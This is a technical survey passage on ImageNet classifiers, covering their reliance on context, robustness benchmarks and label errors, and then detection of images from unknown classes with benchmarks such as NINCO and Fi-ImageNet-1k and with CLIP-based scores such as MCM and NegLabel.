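Training the network ten times longer made it agree slightly less with people when it used the original labels, but longer training helped once both changes were made. The gain was only in accuracy on known classes. Roady and colleagues had found that sigmoids made a network trained on ImageNet classes worse at rejecting unfamiliar photographs.

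### Objects without their surroundings

If networks rely on accompanying objects and backgrounds, they should do worse when these are missing. Volkov and colleagues used the boxes in ReImageNet to test this. They cut out each labelled object, which gave 96,051 crops averaging a third of the original picture's area. They also made 38,628 expanded crops, each extending as far as possible without touching another object's box.

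| Model | Full image | Largest object | At least one object | All objects | Expanded crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.6% | 92.2% | 58.0% | 77.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.5% | 79.5% | 90.7% | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 79.6% | 90.9% | 63.7% | 76.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.0% | 82.2% | 93.0% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 69.8% | 81.7% | 59.7% | 65.8% |

The first three networks learned from labelled images. SigLIP2-g learned from captions, and Gemma 4 is a language model that accepts images. Across all the crops, EVA-02 scored 33.5 points lower than on full images, while SigLIP2-g scored 17.6 points lower and Gemma 4 scored 15.7 points lower.

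Cropping removes the background but also changes several other things, so the 33.5 points can't be read as the share of EVA-02's accuracy that comes from the background. On a full image with a strawberry and an apple, a network needs to name only one of them, whereas the crops test it on both. A network that could recognise strawberries but not apples would score 100% on the full image and 50% on the crops. Many crops are also small, so they become blurred when enlarged. Volkov and colleagues think the networks probably lose so much accuracy because they were trained on full images and not on tight crops.

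These problems have less effect on the results for the largest object, where the three networks lost 9 to 11 points. Some of that loss may come from missing context, but the experiment can't separate context from framing. The higher scores on expanded crops suggest that surroundings help, although those crops cover only objects whose boxes don't overlap another box.

The crops also show that a network can miss the largest object in a picture but recognise a smaller one. EVA-02 did this in more than one image in ten, recognising at least one object in 92.2% of the images but the largest in only 80.6%. Its answer for the full image may therefore refer to an object that a person would barely consider.

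Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, removed natural context by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and placing two to nine of them, chosen at random, on a black background. For an image with four valid labels, for example, they compared those labels with the network's four most probable ones. Networks trained with one label per image were fairly good at finding several objects at once. These networks evidently learn a good deal about the objects themselves and use surrounding objects and backgrounds as additional cues.

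### New photographs of the same classes

A cue that works within ImageNet may fail on pictures from elsewhere. Benjamin Recht and three colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They tried to follow the original process, taking pictures from Flickr, repeating the labelling task, and matching the share of workers who approved each picture's label. Networks still scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original validation set. The networks that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, so years of competition on the same validation set had produced real progress.

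Recht's team thought the drop occurred because the new photographs were slightly harder. Engstrom and colleagues attributed it to a statistical bias in the matching. When only a few workers judge a picture, its approval rate depends partly on chance, so pictures chosen for a high measured rate tend to have a lower true rate. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 percentage points of the drop remained.

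Anzaku and colleagues argue that images with several valid labels cause much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. They cite an estimate that 30.0% of validation images and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images have several valid labels. That difference is too small to have much effect by itself. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was roughly 10 points lower on images with several objects, so increasing the share of such images by 4.4 percentage points would lower overall accuracy by less than half a point. The stronger evidence is that the gap shrinks substantially when Anzaku's team compares all of an image's valid labels with the same number of model predictions. But this measures a different skill, so it doesn't settle why the original score fell.

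ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues introduced in 2019, deliberately varied the conditions that ImageNetV2 had tried to keep the same. They paid people to photograph household objects at home and told them how to turn each object, which room to put it in and where to stand. A chair might lie on its side on a bathroom floor. On the shifted known-class images, which come from the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet-1k, networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

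ReImageNet allows a small test of the same kind because its annotators marked toys, drawings and other imitations. EfficientNetV2 scored 79.0% on 410 such images with a single label, compared with 88.8% on all single-label images. EVA-02 scored 87.3% on the imitations, compared with 91.5% on all single-label images.

It is hard to vary one thing at a time in real photographs. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add controlled amounts of a change, such as snow or a painting style, to pictures of ImageNet classes. They tested more than 40 classifiers on 14 such changes, each at five strengths. For each picture, they could record a classifier's failure point, the smallest amount of change at which it gives a wrong label. The ranking of the classifiers depended on the kind of change and its strength, so a single average can hide the conditions under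 which a network fails. Networks pretrained without labels withstood the changes better than networks pretrained with labels on a larger dataset.

### Errors in the derived test sets

Many of the test sets for shifted images use ImageNet-1k's list of classes, so they can inherit its ambiguities. Volkov and colleagues estimated how often these test sets' labels are wrong using GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models that tend to make different mistakes. They counted how often the label contradicted the models' answer on images where both models agreed. For comparison, they did the same with ReImageNet's labels on the matching classes.

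| Test set | Contents | ImageNet-1k, new labels | Test set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, toys and other renditions | 3.0% | 5.0% | 1.7 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects in odd positions | 5.3% | 9.0% | 1.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs in the original style | 4.7% | 11.2% | 2.4 |
| CounterAnimal | Animals against unusual backgrounds | 2.0% | 4.8% | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 4.7% | 13.4% | 2.8 |
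| ImageNet-A | Photographs that networks got wrong | 2.6% | 14.8% | 5.8 |

Volkov and colleagues treat the difference between the two percentages as a lower bound on the extra label errors. This holds only if the two models are as reliable on the derived images as on the originals. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose photographs because a network had misclassified them, so the ratio of 5.8 may well be too high.

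The estimates still indicate that faulty labels can explain a fair part of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 but very little of the drop on ObjectNet. For ImageNetV2, they imply at least 436 extra label errors among 10,000 images. If networks gave the right answer in all of these cases, the errors would account for about 4 of the 11 to 14 points lost. For ObjectNet the figure is also 436, but among 18,574 images, which would explain only about 2 of the 40 to 45 points. Most of ObjectNet's effect must come from the unusual positions, viewpoints and settings.

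Faulty labels also can't explain why a network labels an elephant seal "sea lion". The list has no label for elephant seals, so even complete and correct labels for every training photograph would not include one.

### Texture and shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks recognise an object by its shape or its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), they made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the surface of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched one of the two classes, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a 50-layer ResNet did so about 22% of the time.

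They then repainted ImageNet's training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape about 81% of the time. The same kind of network can therefore learn to use either shape or texture, depending on which one predicts the labels in its training set. Reliance on texture has little to do with wrong labels, because the texture of elephant skin predicts the label "elephant" very well even when the photographs are labelled correctly.

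Tom Burgert and colleagues challenged the conclusion in 2025, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that pitting two cues against each other shows which one a network favours, but not how much it needs each. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour in ordinary pictures and measured how far accuracy fell. By this test, convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts, and newer designs and training methods reduce that dependence.

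The two experiments measure different things, so both results can be true. A network may rely mostly on small outlines in normal photographs and still follow texture when it conflicts with the overall shape. Reliance on local shape is also consistent with the fooling images of 2014, in which rows of buttons were enough for a network to choose "remote control" with high confidence. Burgert's method is the better guide to ordinary photographs, because they rarely combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin.

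### The person categories

The full ImageNet database also has categories for people. In September 2019, the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford used a website, ImageNet Roulette, to show the public how a classifier applies them. The site found the faces in an uploaded photograph and labelled each one with a network trained on those categories. Some labels were occupations, but others were insults or racial slurs. The categories came from WordNet, which has entries for many kinds of people, including "kleptomaniac" and "hypocrite". A photograph of a face can't show whether such a word applies, but the network had to pick a label from its list for every face.

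ImageNet's team had been reviewing these categories, and within days of the website's launch it announced that it would remove about 600,000 pictures of people. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues report judging 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories to be offensive or sensitive. They found that a photograph could illustrate only 158 of the remaining 1,239 well. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) calls large image datasets such as ImageNet a "pyrrhic victory" for computer vision, and gives the labelling of people as one reason.

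The removal had little effect on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, because ImageNet-1k has only three classes for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. People also appear in many photographs with other labels, such as "military uniform" and "bikini".

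## Test images from outside the thousand classes, 2019–2026

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) report that the classifier EVA-02 accepts about 1% of unknown-class images as familiar when the images are photographs of plants, and 65% when they are pictures the team found in ImageNet's own validation set. The measured error rate depends heavily on how researchers choose the test images, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside a thousand classes.

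### ImageNet-O

Before 2019, researchers mostly tested ImageNet classifiers on images borrowed from other datasets, such as textures and scenes, or on synthetic blobs. Some of these differ so much from ordinary photographs that simple statistics of the pixels give them away. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted unknown images that looked like ImageNet photographs, and built a set called ImageNet-O:

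1. They took the full ImageNet database and deleted the ImageNet-1k images.
2. They ran the rest through a 50-layer ResNet and kept the images that it labelled with high confidence.
3. From these they picked 2,000 clear pictures by hand.

One of the pictures shows a Tyrannosaurus rex, which is not on the list, although triceratops is. The team used the validation photographs of 200 ImageNet-1k classes as the known images.

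The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is high if the images with the lowest confidence are nearly all unknown. A random ranking scores 16.7%, the share of unknown images in the test (2,000 out of 12,000). The 50-layer ResNet scored 16.2%, slightly worse than guessing, which is unsurprising because the unknown images were chosen for its high confidence on them. But networks that were not used to select the images did little better. A 152-layer ResNet scored 18.0%, and a Vision Transformer called DeiT-base scored 24.8%.

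ImageNet-O is good evidence that different networks make the same confident mistakes, but it can't show how often they make them, because it includes only images that the ResNet used to select them had confidently misclassified.

### Sets chosen by category

In 2021, Huang and Li assembled four test sets to evaluate MOS, their method that adds an "others" category to each group of classes. Many later papers reused these test sets. The last two columns give the FPR@95 of two scores on a 101-layer ResNet.

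| Set | Contents | Images | Confidence | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 classes of plant | 10,000 | 63.7% | 96.3% |
| SUN | 50 kinds of natural scene, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | 80.0% | 88.4% |
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 10,000 | 81.4% | 89.8% |
| Textures | Patterns such as stripes | 5,640 | 82.7% | 52.2% |

Each set covers a narrow subject, and the choice of subject can decide which score looks best. Someone who tested only on textures would choose the Mahalanobis score, which wrongly accepts 96% of the plants. The plants have also become too easy for newer networks. In the 2026 tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, seven of eight networks had an FPR@95 below 2% on the plants, and the other, a ResNet-50, had 31.4%.

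The Semantic Shift Benchmark covers a wider range of subjects. Vaze and colleagues chose its classes, some close and some distant, by how far they are from ImageNet-1k in WordNet. But WordNet distance describes how a dictionary arranges its entries, and two distant entries can fit the same photograph.

Papers also used different test sets, so their results were hard to compare. OpenOOD, a benchmark released in 2022 and followed by a second version in 2023, gathered existing sets, including iNaturalist, Textures and the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Every method can now be tested on the same sets, but OpenOOD doesn't correct the mistakes in them.

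### Known objects in the unknown images

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common test sets for anything on the ImageNet-1k list. They found that some categories overlap with a listed class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" and "rainbow lorikeet" in the Semantic Shift Benchmark does with "lorikeet". Other pictures happen to contain a listed object. Photographs of table knives often include a plate, and many of the "striped" textures are zebras.

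The table combines Bitterwolf and colleagues' counts with the FPR@95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues measured for EVA-02. The last column uses only the images left in the samples after Bitterwolf and colleagues removed those showing objects from the thousand classes.

| Test set | Images showing a listed class | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
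| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, close classes | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, distant classes | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |

OpenImage-O contains 17,632 varied photographs from another dataset. People had checked these photographs for objects in the ImageNet-1k classes. Species is a collection of images of plants, animals and fungi supposedly outside those classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues had used to test the maximum logit. Its largest group is fungi, most of which fit the ImageNet-1k class "mushroom".

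These mistakes also affect older results. Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on photographs from classes that had been dropped from the contest, but about 27% of those photographs show something on the current list. Over 40% of the images that Vaze and colleagues used for unknown classes close to the known ones also show something on the list.

Contamination can make a better network look worse. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a large fruit bat, with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which are on the list, and the test counted this as a false positive. A ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was so low that the check rejected the picture, which the test counted as a success.

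Contamination can also hide differences between detection scores. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, a Vision Transformer's FPR@95 fell by 25.6 points using the confidence score and by 33.2 points using the Mahalanobis score. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the "false positives" on Species contained an object from one of ImageNet's thousand classes.

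A perfect detector would score worse than EVA-02 on Places, because 59.5% of the Places pictures show an object on ImageNet's list. If it accepted 95% of those pictures and rejected all the others, its FPR@95 would be 0.95 × 59.5%, or about 57%, compared with 25.3% for EVA-02. EVA-02 must therefore have rejected more than half of the pictures that show a listed object. Many of those objects are probably small or in the background. But Rozumnyi and colleagues report whichever of 21 detectors has the lowest FPR@95 on each set, and on a contaminated set this favours detectors that reject known objects.

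### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a replacement, NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species and the rest from collections of food, scenes and other subjects. The three researchers inspected every image themselves, with a network's five most likely labels displayed beside it to help them remember the thousand classes.

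The researchers excluded anything that even one of an ImageNet class's names might cover. The "orangutan" class, for example, also has the scientific name of the Bornean species. A Sumatran orangutan doesn't fit that name, but they left it out because it is still an orangutan. For the test images, they looked for difficult and varied classes.

Their main figure is the average FPR@95 over the 64 classes, in which each class counts equally. The best combination they tested, a pretrained Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score, averaged 27.5%, but its results for individual classes varied enormously:

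| Unknown class | Images accepted | Usual wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
| Doughnut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

The fur seal is close to the elephant seal example, and here the result can be compared directly with that of a Vision Transformer trained on the labels of the full ImageNet database, which include "fur seal". That network labelled 92% of the same photographs "fur seal" and only 6% as sea lions, so the photographs contain enough information to tell the animals apart. The network that accepted 98% of them had also been pretrained on the full database before being trained on the thousand classes. It may have lost the distinction during that second stage, or kept it in a form that the Mahalanobis score doesn't detect.

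### What larger pretraining changed

NINCO also shows more clearly how pretraining affects the detection of unknown images. These are average FPR@95 figures for pairs of networks with the same design but different pretraining. "Best score" is the lowest figure among the eleven scores tested.

| Network | Pretraining | Accuracy on ImageNet-1k | Confidence | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 81.1% | 69.5% | 57.1% |
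| ViT-B | Full ImageNet | 86.0% | 51.9% | 27.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 84.4% | 64.7% | 58.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Full ImageNet | 86.3% | 47.2% | 40.5% |
| BiT, a ResNet | None | 78.0% | 78.8% | 64.1% |
| BiT, a ResNet | Full ImageNet | 82.3% | 67.8% | 40.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | None | 84.9% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT, 300 million photographs | 86.8% | 63.2% | 55.7% |

Pretraining on the full ImageNet database made the networks more accurate, which generally improved the confidence score. It also gave them features that worked better with scores such as Mahalanobis. The pretrained BiT is less accurate than the ConvNeXt-B without pretraining, but with its best score it accepts far fewer unknown images.

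More training data and higher accuracy did not always make a classifier better at detecting images from outside its classes. Adding the much larger JFT collection raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by almost two points, but its best result on NINCO, a set of such images, got slightly worse.

Networks pretrained on the full database may have done better because they had already been trained on some of the "unknown" classes. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between NINCO classes that overlap with the full database and those that don't, so recognition of previously encountered classes is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

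A detector that works well on photographs may still fail on other images. The team also tried 17 kinds of synthetic picture, including the plain black, white and grey images a broken camera might produce. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the pictures. ViM and Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, both accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while the ordinary confidence check rejected them all.

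### ImageNet-OOD

Most of NINCO's photographs come from outside ImageNet, so a detector might reject some of them because they look different rather than because they show something new. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues took their images from the full ImageNet database, whose makers had collected them in the same way as ImageNet-1k. They then narrowed the categories down:

1. They removed the thousand classes and every broader or narrower category in WordNet.
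2. They removed all living things, because WordNet's categories for them are inconsistent. "Herbivore", for instance, is not listed as a broader category of "cattle".
3. They removed categories that might fall under a broader reading of the known classes, as a cat might for a network trained to tell dogs from vehicles.
4. They spent 20 hours choosing categories that people can tell apart from the listed ones by eye. This ruled out "viola", which is hard to tell from a violin, and "aqualung", which nearly always appears on a scuba diver.
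5. They spent another six hours removing images with doubtful labels.

The resulting dataset, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It is fairly clean, but the second step excludes elephant seals, fur seals and every other animal that a network might mistake for one on ImageNet's list.

Yang and colleagues compared nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. These are average AUROC figures for six of them:

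| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B, a relative of ASH-S | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |

ASH-B is 5.5 points better than confidence on OpenImage-O, but the advantage disappears on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine scores beats confidence by as much as one point. Yang and colleagues think the newer scores respond more to changes in appearance than to changes in class.

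Several experiments support this. In one, researchers enlarged part of a photograph of an ostrich, and the network still labelled it correctly with 98% confidence. However, the ViM score ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, and the altered one as more familiar than only 61.6%.

The scores were also tested on ResNets with random weights. No images are familiar to an untrained network, so a score should separate sets of images no better than chance. The result for ImageNet-OOD was close to the 50% expected by chance, but blurred ImageNet photographs scored as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. Some of the apparent success on altered images can therefore come from the pixels and the network's design, without any learning.

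The maximum logit's small gain on ImageNet-OOD is less useful than it looks. Compared with confidence, it ranks known images higher when the network has mislabelled them but ranks unknown images no lower, so a check based on it accepts more wrong labels. When the task was to accept only correctly labelled images, confidence had an AUROC of 86.9% and the maximum logit 84.1%.

The finding that newer scores add almost nothing applies to convolutional networks that were not pretrained on larger datasets. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score nearly halved the FPR@95 of a pretrained Vision Transformer, from 51.9% to 27.5%. Some of that reduction could come from differences in appearance. The two results are also hard to compare because ImageNet-OOD includes no animals, while most NINCO classes come from Species.

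### Unknown images inside ImageNet-1k

When the Prague group relabelled the validation set as ReImageNet, its annotators left 2,597 of the 50,000 images without a class. In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues described how they checked these images and turned some of them into another test set, Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Two annotators who knew the list of classes well examined each picture separately. They had several aids:

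- a description by GPT-5.4, which could choose a listed class or suggest something else
- reverse image search, to find where the picture came from
- the original ImageNet label
- the listed classes that a model considered most similar to the picture
- the classes to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved images with the same original label

Two annotators judged each picture. An annotator could call it unknown only if it showed no listed object and they could name what it did show. If the two disagreed, a third joined them, and they marked the picture as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

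| Mark in ReImageNet | Images | Verified as unknown | Shows a listed class | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No ImageNet-1k class" | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| "Uncertain" | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Of the images marked "no ImageNet-1k class", 42% showed something from the list. Trained people evidently also find it difficult to decide that none of a thousand labels fits.

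ReImageNet reported that 1,886 validation images (3.8%) showed nothing from the list, which matches neither of these totals. The 2,597 candidates (5.2%) include images that the annotators were merely unsure about, while the 655 verified images (1.3%) had to pass a stricter test. The figure of 1,886 may come from a different stage of ReImageNet's annotation, but Rozumnyi and colleagues don't say.

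If all 980 ambiguous images also showed nothing from the list, the total would be 1,635, or 3.3%. The share of such images in the validation set is therefore probably between 1.3% and 3.3%, if ReImageNet's annotators were right about the images they assigned to a class.

The 655 images cover 522 things, and 58% of the images show animals. In 358 images, the subject is a close relative of the class ImageNet had assigned. A tayra, a South American member of the weasel family, was labelled "weasel", and a diesel locomotive was labelled "electric locomotive". Other labels are much further from the subject, such as "wool" for a cloudy sky.

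### How networks did on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 post-hoc detectors each. Their known images were the 48,365 validation images that were neither verified as unknown nor ambiguous.

| Network | Parameters | FPR@95, confidence | FPR@95, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 85.8% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 88 million | 78.0% | 73.3% |
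| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 78.0% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 78.3% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 79.1% | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 198 million | 77.3% | 67.8% |
| EVA-02-L | 305 million | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 6.7 billion | 80.2% | 64.4% |

DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, also learned its features without labels. It has about 260 times as many parameters as the ResNet50, but its FPR@95 is only 16 points lower. The team tried 22 more classifiers, and none had an FPR@95 below 64.4%.

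Pretraining on the full ImageNet database helped less here than on NINCO. Across seven pairs of networks, it lowered the best FPR@95 by an average of 4.7 points. For the ViT, ConvNeXt and BiT pairs in the earlier table, it lowered the figure by 7 to 11 points, compared with 18 to 30 on NINCO. (The two papers use different sets of detectors and different averages, so this is only a rough comparison.)

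For EVA-02, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an FPR@95 of 65.0% on their own set, 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD, 16.9% on NINCO and 1.2% on the iNaturalist plants. They used the test results to choose the best of the 21 detectors for each set. Someone who has to choose a detector in advance will usually do worse. For example, NECO was the best detector for EVA-02 on ImageNet-OOD but accepted 71.8% of the unknown images on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

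The 65.0% figure is based on only 655 images, so its margin of error is almost 4 points either way. That is too wide to tell whether EVA-02 or DINOv3 is better, but the gap between Fi-ImageNet-1k and NINCO is far larger than the margin of error can explain.

A more serious limitation is that the set contains only unknown images that the search engine or the workers who built ImageNet had wrongly matched to a listed class. It is therefore a good test of how classifiers handle difficult unknown images, but results on it are a poor estimate of how they handle typical ones.

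Some of the images may also be more familiar to the networks than their new labels suggest, because ImageNet's training photographs probably contain similar mistakes. If some training photographs labelled "weasel" show tayras, a network has learned to classify tayras as weasels, and a detector is unlikely to reject one. Nobody can separate this effect from ordinary confusion without checking the training photographs too. Other researchers can't check the 655 images yet, because the team plans to release them only once the paper is accepted.

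### From a detection rate to wrong labels

Suppose a classifier receives 900 known images and 100 unknown ones, and its check uses the threshold that accepts 95% of known images. It accepts 855 of the 900. The number of unknown images it accepts depends on which test gives the right FPR@95 for them:

| Test set, EVA-02 | FPR@95 | Unknown images accepted | Share of accepted images that are unknown |
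|---|---|---|---|
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 65 | 65/920, or 7.1% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 17 | 17/872, or 1.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 1 | 1/856, or 0.1% |

Every unknown image that the check accepts gets a wrong label. Without the check, unknown images would make up 10% of the accepted images, and in the hardest case the check only lowers their share to about 7%. In that case it rejects 35 unknown images and 45 known ones, so most of the images it rejects belong to classes on the list. At NINCO's rate, it would reject 83 unknown images and still 45 known ones.

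The row that applies depends on where the unknown images come from. A classifier of seaside animals that keeps receiving pictures of unlisted seals will probably do about as badly as the first row shows, or worse, given the 98% figure for Galápagos fur seals. A classifier that occasionally receives a picture of an unlisted plant may have results close to those in the last row.

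## Classifiers whose labels are words, 2021–2026

Adding the label "elephant seal" to an ordinary ImageNet classifier requires collecting photographs of elephant seals and training a new output layer. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, takes its labels as text, so a user can add one by typing it. Radford, Kim and colleagues present CLIP as an alternative to classifiers whose outputs can't change after training (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP still chooses from the labels it is given, so whether it removes the problem of the closed list depends on what those labels are.

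### Learning from captions

OpenAI collected 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, it searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Most of the queries came from English Wikipedia, but OpenAI also added every WordNet synset not already on the list. CLIP's training pictures therefore probably include many things that are in WordNet but not in ImageNet-1k, such as elephant seals.

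CLIP has two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers (512 in one common version), and a text encoder turns text into a list with the same number of entries. CLIP measures how well the picture and text match by cosine similarity, which means treating each list as a vector, scaling it to length 1, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a better match.

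Training repeats these steps:

1. Take 32,768 pictures with their captions and encode them all.
2. Compute the similarity of every picture with every caption. This gives about 1.07 billion pairings, of which only 32,768 are real.
3. For each picture, apply softmax across all the captions and compute the cross-entropy loss with the real caption as the target. Do the same for each caption across all the pictures.
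4. Adjust both encoders to reduce the loss.

The team had first trained a network to write each caption word by word, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes far more slowly.

CLIP trains with the same loss as an ordinary ImageNet classifier, except that its "classes" are captions and change with every batch. The right caption for each picture is always in the batch, so CLIP, like a closed-set classifier, never trains on a picture that fits none of the available labels.

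### A list that anyone can edit

CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs by encoding the thousand class names, usually inside phrases such as "a photo of a sea lion", and giving each picture the name whose encoding is most similar to its own. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training photographs for the task. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP matched the original 50-layer ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the dataset's training images. An earlier zero-shot attempt they cite reached 11.5% accuracy.

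Later models of this kind are more accurate. On ReImageNet's corrected labels, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured 73.5% accuracy for CLIP-B/16, a small version of CLIP, and 88.6% for SigLIP2-g, a model from 2025. EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's own labels, scored 91.5%.

An editable list of labels helps when a class has the wrong name. Most of the animals in ImageNet's "black-footed ferret" class are pets, so ReImageNet renames the class "domestic ferret". Kisel and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 recognised 91% of the domestic ferrets in pictures that an expert had relabelled, compared with 60% for EVA-02.

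But once someone has written down the thousand names, the list is closed again. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, point out that models like CLIP match every picture to one of the names they receive, even if none is relevant. In their example, a picture of a tree gets the label "bird". If s_c is the picture's similarity to name c, then

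probability of name c = e^(s_c/τ) / (e^(s_1/τ) + … + e^(s_1000/τ))

The temperature τ controls how strongly softmax amplifies the differences between similarity scores. CLIP may have learned to recognize elephant seals, but it can't return "elephant seal" if that name isn't on the list of labels.

### Maximum concept matching

Ming's team proposed a check called maximum concept matching (MCM). It converts an image's similarities to the label words into probabilities and uses the largest as its score. This applies Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score to similarities with words. MCM needs no training and no examples of unknown images.

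Softmax tends to hurt the detection of unfamiliar images in ordinary classifiers, whose logits are already far apart, but Ming and colleagues argue that it helps with CLIP, whose similarities lie close together. For an unknown image, the similarities are nearly the same for every name. A known image's top similarity may be only slightly higher than an unknown image's, but it exceeds the known image's other similarities by a larger margin, which softmax takes into account. The team proves that softmax can't raise the false positive rate if the similarities of unknown images are even enough and the temperature is above a certain value.

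The temperature changes what MCM measures. Ming's team uses τ = 1. The similarities differ so little that the score is then close to

(1/1000) × e^(largest similarity − average similarity)

so it depends on the lead over the average name. With τ = 0.01, which Rozumnyi and colleagues use, the score depends almost entirely on the nearest rivals. Synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook" can then lower the score, as they lower confidence in an ordinary classifier. Results at one temperature are therefore only a rough guide to results at the other.

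MCM works very well with short lists of labels. Ming's team tested it with plants, scenes and textures as the unknown images, and its average FPR@95 was 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes and 32.6% with a hundred. With all thousand classes, its average AUROC was 91.5%. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that its FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k averaged 79.7% across eight models, so it accepted about four in five unknown images.

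### Negative labels

*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced NegLabel, which gives the picture other words to match. It adds a long list of negative labels, words for things outside the known classes, and measures how much of the total similarity falls on the known names:

score = K / (K + N)

K is the sum of e^(s/τ) over the known names, and N is the same sum over the negative labels. Without negative labels, N is zero and every image scores 1. The negative labels resemble the reject classes that other researchers trained with photographs of things outside the known classes, but each negative label is only a word.

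Suppose the known names are "sea lion", "Samoyed" and "violin", and τ is 0.01. The similarities below are invented:

| Photograph | Sea lion | Samoyed | Violin | MCM | Negative label "elephant seal" | NegLabel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.99995 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Elephant seal | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.9997 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

For the elephant seal, "sea lion" leads "Samoyed" by 0.08. Dividing by 0.01 and exponentiating turns this lead into a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, so MCM is almost 1. A threshold high enough to reject the photograph would also reject many known images. With the negative label added, "elephant seal" leads "sea lion" by 0.03, a factor of about 20, and the score falls to 1/(1 + 20), or 0.05. A threshold of 0.5 now separates the two photographs.

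Adding a negative label unrelated to the image barely changes the score. If the added word were "teapot", with a similarity of 0.14, the elephant seal would still score more than 0.999.

Because K is a sum over all the known names, two synonymous names can split the probability between them without lowering the score. NegLabel therefore also avoids the laptop problem.

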